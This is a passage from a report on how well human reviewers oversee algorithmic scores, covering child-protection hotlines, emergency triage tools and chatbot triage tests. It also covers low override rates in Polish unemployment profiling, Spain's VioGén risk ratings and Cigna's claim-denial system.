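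This county's teams made better decisions when they could see the scores, even though their decisions matched high scores no more often than they would have otherwise. A manager who monitored the county through its override rate would have missed this improvement. Staff can benefit from a score without agreeing with it more often, so an agency that pushes them towards agreement could lose the benefit.

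### Results for particular groups

Without the score, Black, Hispanic and low-income children later suffered more harm than other children, and girls suffered more than boys. With the score, each of these gaps was roughly 50% to 80% smaller. None of the reductions was statistically significant alone, but together they were very unlikely to be due to chance.

When teams did not see the score, they were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similarly low scores. The gap disappeared when teams saw the score, with no measurable increase in harm to the children who were investigated less often.

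This result rests on very few families. The trial included only 170 Black children, and the smallest group that Grimon and Mills compared had 23. Because reports in the trial named 2.2 children on average, those 23 may come from only about ten families. The result held up in several statistical checks, but they can't make up for such a small group. Before-and-after studies of racial gaps in Allegheny cover far more cases but lack random assignment.

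### Staff with a score against the score alone

To assess whether people are still needed when a score is available, Grimon and Mills had to estimate how an automatic rule would have performed. The trial had no group in which the score alone decided, because state law requires some investigations and forbids others regardless of the score.

The researchers took the children whose scores had been withheld, ranked them by score, and supposed that the county had followed a rule of investigating the top 30%. If the staff had made the same decision as the rule, the child's outcome was already known. If the staff had investigated a child whom the rule would have passed over, the researchers assumed that closing the case would have done no harm, an assumption that favours the rule. If the staff had closed a case that the rule would have investigated, the researchers had to guess how much an investigation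 would have helped, so they tried a range of values.

For plausible values, staff with scores did somewhat better than this generous version of the rule, but the difference was well within the margin of error. The trial shows fairly convincingly that people decide better with a score than without one, but it does not show that they prevent more harm than following the score alone would.

The comparison is more reliable about which children would have been investigated, because that part requires no guesses about their health. The rule would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff did without a score. It would also have broken state law in some cases, such as by closing a report of sexual abuse because the child had no history with the county.

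Grimon and Mills also considered a narrower form of automation, requiring teams to investigate every child who scores 20. When teams closed such cases without seeing the score, later harm to the children was far above average, so a requirement might have helped them. Teams that saw the score closed about as many of these cases, but the children in them did much better (a difference significant only at the 10% level). The teams had apparently got better at identifying the children in danger. Requiring them to investigate the remaining cases would have increased the county's investigations by a fifth, for a fairly small further gain.

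### Fading effects in the western county

Haim and Vaithianathan are more favourable to firm rules. They suggest that agencies could presume that high-scoring reports need an investigation and ask teams to give reasons for closing one. They argue that the score predicts removals better than the teams' decisions do. But the comparison favours the model, because the model predicts removals, whereas the teams were judging imminent danger.

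Haim and Vaithianathan's study relied on a technical limitation that kept scores out of the county's afternoon sessions after the launch in December 2021. The data cover about 130,000 observations from October 2020 to September 2023, each pairing one child with one report. Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the score led teams to screen in fewer low-risk reports and to choose the informal assessment for more of the low-risk families they did screen in. The effects were modest and faded after the first months.

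The abstract describes a difference-in-differences analysis, which would compare the change in morning decisions after the launch with the change in afternoon decisions. Unreliable timestamps made this impossible, according to the article's limitations section, so the actual design is weaker. Only 12,243 observations have a session label, and all of them date from after the launch.

Morning teams screened in 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average score was 11 in both sessions. The sessions more likely handled different kinds of report than differed because of the score. If the score did cause the gap, it led to many more investigations, which is the opposite of the main conclusion. Without labels from before the launch, nobody can check whether the gap already existed.

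The estimates also depend on whether the researchers measure use of the score or its availability. With all controls included, teams that used the score screened in low-risk and medium-risk reports about nine percentage points less often. Teams that had the score available screened in low-risk reports about four points less often, medium-risk reports about two points less often, and high-risk reports about five points more often. Use is the less reliable measure because team leaders chose when to consult the score and may have done so for unusual cases. Results for repeat reports are also inconsistent. In one analysis, children whose teams had used the score were less likely to be reported again within two years, but in another, with a smaller sample, they were more likely to be reported again.

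The fading still matters, because team leaders consulted the score more over time while their decisions changed less. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that the teams had either learned from the score or become used to looking at it without acting on it. They add that the model may have become less accurate. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills compared children reported early and late in their trial and found no sign that the benefit wore off, but they followed the county for less than a year and a half.

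Haim and Vaithianathan compared reports just below each change of colour on the county's dashboard with those just above it. Most of the boundaries made no clear difference, but teams were more likely to screen in a report, and to choose a formal investigation, if it was just over the line from orange to red, even though the underlying risk was almost the same. Some teams apparently treated red as a recommendation, although the county had never told them what to do at each colour.

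### Who built the tools and who evaluated them

Rhema Vaithianathan and her colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics in Auckland developed the Colorado tool, following earlier versions in Allegheny County and elsewhere. She also co-wrote the western county's evaluation, so she was assessing a kind of tool she had helped create. The evaluation describes its weaknesses openly, and its modest results do little to promote the tool.

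Grimon and Mills work at universities in Stockholm and Indiana and had funding from a research centre at Princeton. But their trial was part of a research programme that Vaithianathan helped to lead, and her centre supplied the scores and the random assignments. They registered their plan before analysing the data and took their main outcome from hospital records, which limits how much these ties could have influenced the result.

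The Allegheny researchers were at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, the county's main city, and a local foundation paid for the study of the fault. Chouldechova, who worked on both Allegheny studies, had earlier co-written an article with Vaithianathan. All these researchers also depended on a county for data, and a county that expects embarrassing findings can refuse to share it. The published evidence may therefore come disproportionately from agencies that run their hotlines well. Allegheny, to its credit, let outsiders study its mistake.

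### What the hotlines had in common

In all three counties, the person deciding had more to go on than a number, and had the power to act on it.

| | Allegheny County | Colorado county | Western county |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A screener and a supervisor | A team of about six | A team of up to four |
| Evidence besides the score | The call itself and the county's records | The caller's account and the family's records | The caller's account and the family's records |
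| Time for each report | 25 to 35 minutes, with the write-up | Under 15 minutes in about three cases out of four | About 15 minutes |
| Freedom to disagree | Full, except that closing a mandatory case needed a supervisor's approval | Full | Full |
| Practice without a score | Senior screeners, before the launch | All teams, throughout the trial | Afternoon teams, after the launch |

The evidence is strongest for the value of independent information. Allegheny's staff could compensate for missing history because they could easily look up the correct records and also had the caller's account. If they had seen only the score and a summary drawn from the same faulty queries, the summary would have confirmed the wrong score. Reviewers elsewhere who receive only a scored file are in that position, so the Allegheny results are weak evidence of how well they would do.

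Time and authority are plausible conditions, but these studies can't show how much of either is necessary, because no county varied them. Fifteen minutes with several colleagues was apparently enough in Colorado, but a lone reviewer might not manage in six, the average at the invented service. The Colorado teams also had to decide unanimously, so one doubtful member could prolong the discussion. This may have contributed to the result, although the trial did not compare teams with individuals.

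Allegheny County staff overrode the score even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so. Without that requirement, there might have been more overrides, and they might have been better or worse. De-Arteaga and colleagues recommend leaving staff free to contradict the score and call for controlled experiments to find out which parts of the process matter.

Colorado's teams decided some cases without a score every week of the trial, so they stayed in practice, and the 29% fall in injuries comes from that period. After the trial, the county made scores available for every report. It is unknown whether staff still judge as well after several years with scores always available. An agency could preserve some of the practice by permanently withholding the score for a small random share of reports, though those children would lose whatever protection the score would have given them.

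## Human override in medical triage

Hotline teams have usually never met the families they decide about, but a triage nurse in an emergency department can see the patient and notice grey skin or laboured breathing that nobody has typed into the system. Hospitals also learn outcomes sooner, because they know within days which patients needed surgery or intensive care. Both differences should make a nurse's overrides more useful and easier to check, though a chatbot that advises people at home has neither advantage.

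### Five levels of urgency

Many emergency departments sort patients into five levels. *The validity of the canadian triage and acuity scale* describes the Canadian scale, which ties each level to how much danger the patient is in and to a target time for seeing a physician.

| Level | Name | Target time to a physician |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resuscitation | Immediately |
| 2 | Emergent | 15 minutes |
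| 3 | Urgent | 30 minutes |
| 4 | Less urgent | 60 minutes |
| 5 | Non-urgent | 120 minutes |

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) describes two other common scales. In the Manchester Triage System, used in Europe, the nurse follows a flowchart for the patient's complaint and assigns one of five colours, from red to blue. The Emergency Severity Index, used mainly in the United States, is based partly on how many resources, such as scans or blood tests, the patient will probably need.

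Software can calculate the triage level from the complaint and vital signs that the nurse enters. If she overrides it, she changes how long the patient should wait. Suppose the software puts a man with stomach pain at level 3, but he is pale and sweating, so the nurse moves him to level 2. His target wait falls from 30 minutes to 15, and everyone he overtakes waits a little longer. She may also get the same result without an override by recording his pain as severe instead of moderate, so a count of overrides can understate her influence.

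### Changed scores in a Canadian study

Physician's Weekly summarises a study of 229,744 adults at one large emergency department, where software calculated each patient's triage level on the Canadian scale and a nurse could change it. Nurses changed 19,566 of the levels (8.51%), mostly to more urgent ones.

The researchers grouped the changed cases twice, by the computer's level and by the nurse's, and compared how often patients at each level died, were admitted or had an intensive care consultation. At levels 1 and 2, these outcomes were at least as common under the nurses' levels as under the computer's, and at levels 4 and 5 they were less common.

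Nurses changed the computer's level for all of these patients. The comparison at levels 4 and 5 is therefore largely between patients whom nurses moved up out of those levels and patients they moved down into them. Those who moved up did worse, as expected if the nurses had noticed something real. The study shows that nurses sorted these patients better than the software did, but not that the overrides prevented deaths.

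The result may also be partly circular, because physicians see the triage level, and a level 2 label may itself make them more likely to admit a patient. This objection is weaker for deaths than for admissions. The comparison also leaves out the 210,178 patients whose level nobody changed, so it can't show how many mistakes the nurses missed. Their high rate of agreement is less worrying than it would be among doctors who sign an insurer's denials, because the nurses entered many of the facts behind the score.

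*Validation of a five-level triage system in pediatric trauma* reports a similar pattern among injured children. After nurses changed the standard levels, the shares of children who were admitted to hospital or had emergency surgery rose at levels 1 and 2 and fell at levels 3 to 5. The changed levels also predicted both outcomes better than the standard ones. Few children are likely to have surgery because of their assigned level, so the surgery result is harder to dismiss as circular.

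### Nurses compared with software

Overrides can help even if the software is more accurate on average, and some evidence suggests it is. In 2005, *Emergency triage* compared a computer tool with nurses who rated patients from memory. Corrected for chance, the tool's agreement with an expert panel was 0.43 out of a possible 1, and the nurses' was 0.26. The nurses also tended to rate patients as less urgent without the tool.

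More recently, *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* used physicians' ratings of about 1,500 children as the standard. Nurses' ratings matched the physicians' for 53% of the children, ChatGPT 4o's for 76% and Grok 3's for 47%. Both models are now old, and agreement with physicians doesn't measure how well a nurse or model identifies children who will get worse.

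In a study that Epocrates summarises, nurses predicted at triage whether each patient would be admitted. Over 46,912 visits they were right 81.6% of the time, compared with 85.4% for a machine learning model, and combining the two did no better than the model alone. These nurses had a different job from those in the Canadian study, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The Canadian nurses stepped in for about one patient in 12, presumably when something looked wrong. The nurses in this study had to make a prediction about every patient, and they were predicting admission, which is only loosely related to how soon a doctor should see someone.

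### Nurses who agree with the system

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (R. Andrew Taylor and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of a machine learning tool at three emergency departments in the north-eastern United States. The tool predicts three risks: death or intensive care, emergency surgery, and admission to hospital. It recommends level 1 or 2 if either of the first two risks is high enough, and otherwise uses the chance of admission to choose among levels 3 to 5 (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, 2026). The nurse sees the recommended level with a short explanation and then assigns her own.

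The data cover 176,648 patients, according to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a press article that quotes the study at length. After the departments introduced the tool, nurses put almost 50% more patients in the two least urgent levels and almost 9% fewer in the most urgent ones. They still identified more of the patients who later died in hospital or needed intensive care, and the most urgent patients reached critical care more than two hours sooner. The study compared the six months before the change with the six months after, so seasonal illness or other changes at the hospitals may explain part of these differences. It also didn't establish whether patients were healthier afterwards.

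Nurses who often agreed with the tool generally did better than the tool alone, and those who seldom agreed did worse than it. Taylor and colleagues note that the first group may have had better clinical judgment, so the result does not show that nurses should agree with the tool more often.

A nurse who agrees with a triage tool more often may be more accurate rather than more influenced by it. Suppose a tool correctly judges whether a patient is urgent 80% of the time, and two nurses assess the same patients without seeing its output. If the nurses' errors are unrelated to the tool's, a nurse who is right 90% of the time will agree with it on 74% of patients, because both will be right on 72% and both wrong on 2%. A nurse who is right 60% of the time will agree with it on only 56%.

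A nurse who always accepts the recommendation does exactly as well as the tool, so the nurses who did better must have gained their advantage in cases where they disagreed with it. Pressure to agree could remove that advantage. The nurses who did worse than the tool might have improved by following it, but a hospital could first read a sample of their overrides to find out what they were getting wrong. To measure the effect of the recommendations, researchers would have to withhold them for randomly chosen patients, as the Colorado county did with its scores.

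The research also has commercial ties. Levin, who co-wrote Taylor's study, works for Danaher Diagnostics, a diagnostics company, as does Steinhart.

### The comparison with the Manchester system

In October 2024, nurses at a busy public hospital in Istanbul triaged 6,000 patients with Infermedica, a commercial AI tool, 6,000 with the Emergency Severity Index and 6,000 with the Manchester system. Boğa reports that the odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester system (odds ratio 0.39, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47).

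This would be strong evidence that the tool saved lives if chance alone had decided which system each patient got. Boğa writes that an algorithm allocated patients at random while balancing age and sex, but also calls the study observational and warns against causal conclusions. The ethics committee approved the study in June 2025, seven months after data collection ended, and waived consent because the study used routine data and involved no intervention beyond standard care. That description is hard to reconcile with a trial in which nurses trained for three days and then set aside the hospital's usual three-colour scale.

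The groups also differed in risk by more than chance would explain. Boğa classed every patient as good, moderate or poor risk by the same standard, based on vital signs and symptoms at arrival. In the Manchester group, 20.0% were poor risk, compared with 9.9% in the Infermedica group. The Manchester patients may have been sicker from the start, in which case more of them would have died under any system. Alternatively, the triage system may have influenced the classification, which would cast doubt on the statistical adjustments for triage level.

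Other figures are puzzling too. In a simple comparison of two groups, a confidence interval this narrow would require roughly 150 deaths with Infermedica and 380 with the Manchester system. That is more than 500 in about three weeks, in a study that excluded patients who were unstable or needed immediate life-saving treatment. For the error rates, two physicians reviewed 300 cases from each group. Boğa gives a rate of 0.93% for Infermedica, which is fewer than three patients out of 300, but the results list 57 errors among 6,000 patients, most of whose files the physicians had not reviewed.

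The odds ratio should therefore not count as evidence that AI triage reduces deaths. It is also little evidence about overrides, because Boğa doesn't report how often nurses departed from the tool's advice or what happened when they did.

### Alerts during emergency calls

An older Danish trial had a much clearer design. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg and colleagues (2021) tested software that analyzed live emergency calls in Copenhagen in 2018 and 2019. When the software detected a possible cardiac arrest, the trial randomized whether the dispatcher received an alert.

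The software flagged 5,242 calls as suspected cardiac arrests, of which 654 were real. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the real arrests with an alert and 90.5% without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet across all calls, the software alone detected 85.0% of arrests, while dispatchers working without it detected 77.5%.

An alert can save a patient only if the dispatcher would otherwise have missed the arrest. In the group without alerts, dispatchers missed only 32 of the 336 arrests that the software flagged. Seven in eight alerts were false, which gave dispatchers good reason to trust their own judgment. Speech recognition has improved greatly since 2019, but a designer should still count the cases that a new tool detects and staff would miss, because there may be few of them even when overall accuracy is high.

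### Chatbots without a clinician

A dispatcher can ignore a false alert, but a person who asks a chatbot about chest pain has no clinician to overrule wrong advice for her. Unless she contacts someone, nobody else sees the case, and she has to notice any mistake herself.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested such advice on 112 invented psychiatric cases. Each case belonged at one of four levels: routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, or immediate assessment. The chatbots chose the wrong level 786 times in almost 1,700 attempts, and 763 of these errors were over-triage. The other 23 were all emergencies for which the chatbots advised assessment within 24 to 48 hours, or 5.5% of the 415 attempts at emergency cases.

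In many of the missed emergencies, the chatbot had detected that the person was deteriorating badly or could no longer stay safe. It assigned the lower level because the message contained no mention of active suicidal intent, violence or another classic sign of an emergency. A reviewer who read the reasons as well as the rating might have caught some of these errors.

The chatbots did worst on cases that needed assessment within a week, where they were right only about 20% of the time. Clinicians also found the middle levels harder. Across all levels, any two clinicians agreed on a case only 63% of the time. Most chatbots put the cases in roughly the right order but set the cut-off for each level too low. When Weilnhammer and colleagues adjusted the cut-offs for each chatbot, accuracy improved without the chatbots missing more emergencies. They tested this on new messages about the same cases,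 so it might not work as well on new patients. Three of the authors work for Microsoft, which sells health chatbots.

### The ChatGPT Health result

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) found nearly the opposite. ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies in a test of 60 clinician-written cases. The under-triaged cases included asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

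*Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) argues that the test was too much like an exam. Its instructions required the chatbot to answer with one of four letters, told it to use only the information in the message and discouraged it from asking questions. The researchers tested five general-purpose models on 17 of their own cases, first under such rules and then as ordinary messages with free-text answers. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.1%.

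One asthma case produced a much larger difference. GPT-5.2 picked the emergency option in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer freely. Two Gemini models changed in the same way, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

The researchers also gave two models Ramaswamy's exact prompts for the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, in 16 versions each. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care every time, even though it had to pick a letter. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 of the 16 asthma versions and 9 of the 16 ketoacidosis versions. Loosening the rules then helped some models and hurt others. The format matters, but its effect depends on the model and the exact wording.

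In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the effect inside three small open models. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether a case was an emergency. While the model was processing the patient's story, the classifier separated emergencies from other cases almost perfectly, whichever answer format the prompt required. The signal was weaker just before the model chose a letter, so the models may have represented the urgency but lost some of that information when selecting an answer. Answering in free text raised accuracy by 17 percentage points in the smallest model but lowered it by 10 in a larger one from the same family.

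### Why the tests disagree

| | Ramaswamy and colleagues | Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Weilnhammer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | ChatGPT Health, a consumer product | Five general models | 15 general models |
| Cases | 60 medical | 17 medical | 112 psychiatric |
| Answer | One of four letters | One of four letters, or free text | One of four levels with reasons, or free text |
| Main result | 51.6% of emergencies under-triaged | 63.6% correct with letters, 70.1% in free text | 5.5% of emergencies under-triaged |

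The answer format can't account for the whole gap, because Weilnhammer's chatbots recognised 94% of emergencies when they too had to choose one of four levels, and 96% when they answered freely.

The cases probably matter more. A language model wrote the psychiatric cases to fit a chosen level of urgency, with enough detail to justify it, and the typical message was 564 words long. Few people in a crisis write that much or include every important fact. Weilnhammer and colleagues mention that OpenEvidence, another AI system, was given the same test as ChatGPT Health and under-triaged 25% of emergencies when it had only the symptoms, but none when it had objective clinical data.

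The results may also depend on the product. ChatGPT Health has its own instructions and settings, which outsiders can't inspect, and neither of the other two studies tested it. Those two studies make 51.6% a poor estimate for chatbots in general, but they can't show that ChatGPT Health is safe.

None of these tests included real users. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned members of the public to handle medical scenarios with or without a chatbot. The models alone chose the right level of care in about 56% of cases, but people using them did so in at most 44%, no better than people without them. The models were older, but the gap suggests that facts and advice get lost in conversation, which a test with one complete message can't detect. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, likewise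 argues that patient-facing systems need to be proven in real triage, where he thinks clinicians still do better.

### Handing the user to a person

A health service could have its chatbot hand cases over to nurses. Suppose 1,000 people write to it in a week, of whom 20 need help immediately and 200 need assessment within 24 to 48 hours. At the error rates in the psychiatric test, the chatbot would hand over 19 of the 20 emergencies and about 95 people from the second group. The nurses could manage that queue, in which one case in six would be an emergency, but they would never see the remaining emergency.

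The service can't use the chatbot's confidence ratings to identify users whose emergencies it has missed. In Weilnhammer's study, chatbots gave a high confidence rating in almost 96% of cases, including all 23 missed emergencies. The handover to a person needs triggers that don't depend on the chatbot's verdict, such as a statement that someone can't be left alone or a request to speak to a person. A follow-up message a few hours later would give some of the users these triggers miss another chance to get help.

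Missing facts are another reason to involve a person. Fraile Navarro and colleagues quote a free-text answer in which a model recommended the emergency department, a same-day appointment or a review within two weeks, depending on the patient's blood pressure. This is sensible advice, but of little use to someone without a blood pressure monitor. The chatbot should ask for the reading and pass the case to a nurse if the user can't give it.

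The nurse also has to know what the chatbot didn't ask. *ALLMTS* treats any symptom missing from the intake note as absent, which is reasonable when a nurse has written a complete note. In a chat, a man with chest pain may not mention it because he hasn't been asked. A handover record should therefore mark each important symptom as present, absent or unknown. It should also include the user's own words, a phone number, a location in case the nurse has to send an ambulance, any advice the chatbot has already given, and whether a relative is writing for the patient.

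When a chatbot hands a user over to a nurse, it should keep the chat open until the nurse has joined. Ending an answer with a helpline number is not enough, because the user has to start again and nobody notices if she never rings. If no nurse is free within, for example, two minutes, the chatbot should put the user on a list for a nurse to ring back and tell her to call the emergency number. The developer of a general chatbot without its own nurses would need an agreement with a service that has them.

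A nurse reading the chat would mostly lower ratings, since nearly all the errors in the psychiatric test were over-triage. The Canadian nurses mostly raised ratings and had the patient in the room, so their record is weak evidence that a nurse can safely tell someone to wait based on a chat.

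## When reviewers approve almost everything

A nurse who takes over from a chatbot adds protection only if she is willing to change its rating. In three large systems, reviewers were formally allowed to overrule the software but seldom did. The reviewers were Polish counsellors who assigned help to unemployed people, Spanish police officers who rated the danger to women who had reported abuse, and doctors at the American insurer Cigna who signed denials of payment.

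### Poland's profiles for unemployed people

From May 2014 to June 2019, Polish job centres sorted everyone who registered as unemployed into three profiles. Software calculated the profile from the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers, such as age and time out of work, came from the person's record, and a counsellor entered the other 16 during an interview. The profile determined which kinds of help the person could apply for. In the early years, about a third of people got the third profile, meant for those furthest from finding work, and most job centres had almost nothing to offer them.

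Counsellors could change the profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to a 2015 labour ministry document cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so many knew how but rarely did it. Changing a profile required a typed justification, while accepting it took no extra work. The software also warned counsellors that it recorded every change, and the ministry could inspect these records.

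Counsellors also had very little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. The average interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. Jedrzej Niklas, in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, attributes the low override rate mainly to lack of time, and also to fear of trouble with supervisors.

The 0.58% figure understates the counsellors' influence, because they also chose how to record each answer. For example, the software's list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor entered "too much competition" for a homeless person whose main problem was the lack of an address. Such choices could affect the profile but never counted as overrides. In the same way, a triage nurse can change a patient's level by recording his pain as severe.

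Polish law did not establish whether counsellors were allowed to correct the software. The constitutional court told parliament this in *Postanowienie z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt S 3/18* (2018), noting that only the staff handbook permitted corrections, and that it required a detailed justification. On the same day, in *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), the court struck down the provision under which the minister had issued the profiling rules, but accepted the lack of a separate appeal against the profile.

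The government then abolished profiling. Its explanation of the repeal, which the Sejm (the lower house of parliament) published, also cites a survey of 327 job centres, in which 44.6% said that profiling did not help them direct support better. Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*, concludes that profiling had become a routine. Staff would say they couldn't offer something because the profile ruled it out, although they had assigned the profile themselves and could have changed it.

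### Spain's risk scores for domestic violence

Spanish police use a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a current or former partner. An officer asks her questions, and the software rates the risk of further violence from no risk to extreme risk. The rating determines her protection. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, officers discreetly check on women with the lowest ratings from time to time, while those with the highest get an alarm button. Officers may raise a rating by hand if they see a greater danger.

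Police officers using Spain's VioGén system leave its risk rating unchanged about 95% of the time. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) traces this figure to a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that officials gave the same figure ten years later. Either little had changed in a decade or the officials were repeating the old number.

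Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, also writes that 95% of officers chose not to alter the rating, which is different from saying that 95% of ratings were left unaltered. The two measures can differ widely. In Poland, almost half the counsellors had changed a profile, but fewer than 1% of profiles had been changed. An officer who accepts 19 ratings out of 20 may still have considered each one carefully.

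Eticas had no access to VioGén's code or data and relied largely on documents and on the experience of women who had been through the system and their lawyers. It cites research suggesting that officers question the rating less when they have more work. It also found it unclear whether the officer or the score's designer is responsible if a woman gets too little protection. An officer who raises a rating presumably also commits her colleagues to more visits and checks, which gives a busy station a reason not to raise it.

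Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. A judicial review examined 98 of these killings, and in 55 of them the woman had been rated at negligible or low risk. These figures don't measure how attentive the officers were. If most women who report abuse get one of the two lowest ratings, many of the women killed will have had those ratings even if the score works fairly well. To assess how well the officers reviewed the scores, an investigator would have to find out what each officer had heard and whether it justified a higher rating.

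The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the government announced a major overhaul of the system in January 2025, after officials faced questions about its effectiveness.

### Cigna's batch denials

Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system checks the diagnosis on each claim against a list of those for which the company will pay for the test or treatment. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes to a company doctor for denial. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained internal records showing that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours altogether. At the invented service's pace of six minutes a claim, the same work would have taken 30,000 hours.

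According to former employees, the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former doctor said signing 50 took ten seconds. The records count only denials, so they don't show the override rate.

Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many of these cases they had handled. It also had a strong financial reason not to have the files read. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and then a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without checking them. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that this would turn down 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 a claim, less than the cost of an ordinary review, so the savings depended on doctors skipping the review that their signatures implied.

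Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system was there to speed up payment, and denied that it let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of them, though the patient still gets the bill when a claim is denied.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, got a $350 bill after Cigna denied coverage for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Few patients go this far, and Cigna estimated in one document that 5% of people would appeal. Some patients sued the company in 2023, according to Crooks and Liars' *Cigna Sued Over Algorithm Used To Deny Claims* (2023). State laws such as Arizona's now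 require a doctor to review each medical denial individually.

### What a low override rate can mean

Reviewers can have a low override rate whether they review recommendations very well or not at all. Suppose two services each make 1,000 recommendations a month, and reviewers at each change ten. One service has an accurate system and careful reviewers, while the other has a poor system and reviewers who change recommendations more or less at random.

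| | Accurate system, careful reviewers | Poor system, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 200 |
| Overrides | 10 | 10 |
| Overrides that correct a mistake | 8 | 2 |
| Overrides that introduce a mistake | 2 | 8 |
| Wrong decisions in the end | 4 | 206 |

Both services have an override rate of 1%, but one makes about 50 times as many wrong decisions as the other. Setting a minimum override rate would make the more accurate service worse, because its reviewers would have to change correct recommendations to meet it.

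The override rate does limit how many mistakes reviewers can correct, since they can't correct more recommendations than they change. If an outside check had found that 10% of Polish profiles were wrong, counsellors' overrides could have corrected at most about 6% of those mistakes. But the Polish figures don't include an error rate, which would have to come from such a check.

Time per case is more informative, but mainly when it is very short. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so Cigna's figure is good evidence that the doctors did not review the claims. A long review is weaker evidence of independent judgment, because the reviewer can still defer to the score. Cigna's figure also doesn't prove that the denials were wrong. Alan Muney, the former executive who developed the system, says it identified claims the company had a right to refuse, and he may be right about many of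 them, but the doctors' signatures are not evidence for or against his claim.

### Why reviewers stop disagreeing

Disagreeing with a system nearly always takes more work than agreeing, and the difference matters more when the workload is heavy. If a Polish counsellor needed three minutes to write a justification, that would have lengthened an average interview by more than half. She might have done that once for someone she was worried about, but probably not for several people a day.

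Targets can weaken review even if they don't cover overrides. Cigna's scorecards counted cases, so a doctor who stopped to read files would have looked slow. Polish job centres earned bonuses for getting people into work, and Flaszyńska describes how this led staff to favour clients who were easy to place. A counsellor had little to gain from moving a hard-to-place person out of the third profile, because she would then have had to find that person a job.

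Fear of blame, which Allegheny's supervisors also faced, similarly encourages reviewers to approve. A counsellor who accepts a wrong profile can at least say she followed the software. An agency can reduce this pressure by examining wrong acceptances as closely as wrong overrides, but it has to look for them because no log marks them as unusual.

Some reviewers also have no basis for disagreeing. Cigna's doctors saw no patient records, and former doctors said the claims lacked even basic details about the patient. The Polish and Spanish reviewers had more to go on because they spoke to the person, but most of what they heard had already gone into the score through the questionnaire. They needed to learn something the questions left out to have a reason to disagree, which is unlikely in a five-minute interview built around those questions. At the child protection hotlines, the score left out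 the allegation itself, so staff always had something to add.

Finally, reviewers may lose the skill they need. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) draws on a 1983 article by Lisanne Bainbridge on what she called the ironies of automation. Automating part of a job can make the rest of it harder, and people get worse at tasks they no longer do. An organisation often automates a task because the machine does it better than its staff, and then asks the same staff to notice when the machine is wrong.

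Poland offers a little evidence against a rapid loss of skill. In January 2020, half a year after profiling ended, Flaszyńska asked all 340 job centres whether they could still identify people who were far from finding work. All 317 that replied said they could. Some had kept the old categories under new letters, but without the limits on what help they could offer. But the job centres were judging themselves, and their counsellors had kept interviewing people throughout, which gave them much more practice than a reviewer gets from only confirming scores on a screen.

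### Green's case against oversight policies

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other texts from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. These seven generally call for reviewers who are free to disagree with the system, who understand it and who weigh other evidence.

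His first objection is that most people can't do what these policies require. An agency may escape a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a reviewer who approves everything. Giving reviewers real discretion doesn't solve the problem, because studies mostly find that people are bad at telling good recommendations from bad ones. London police officers, for example, judged three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were. American judges often disagree with risk scores, but mainly to detain defendants who would have been released under the scores.

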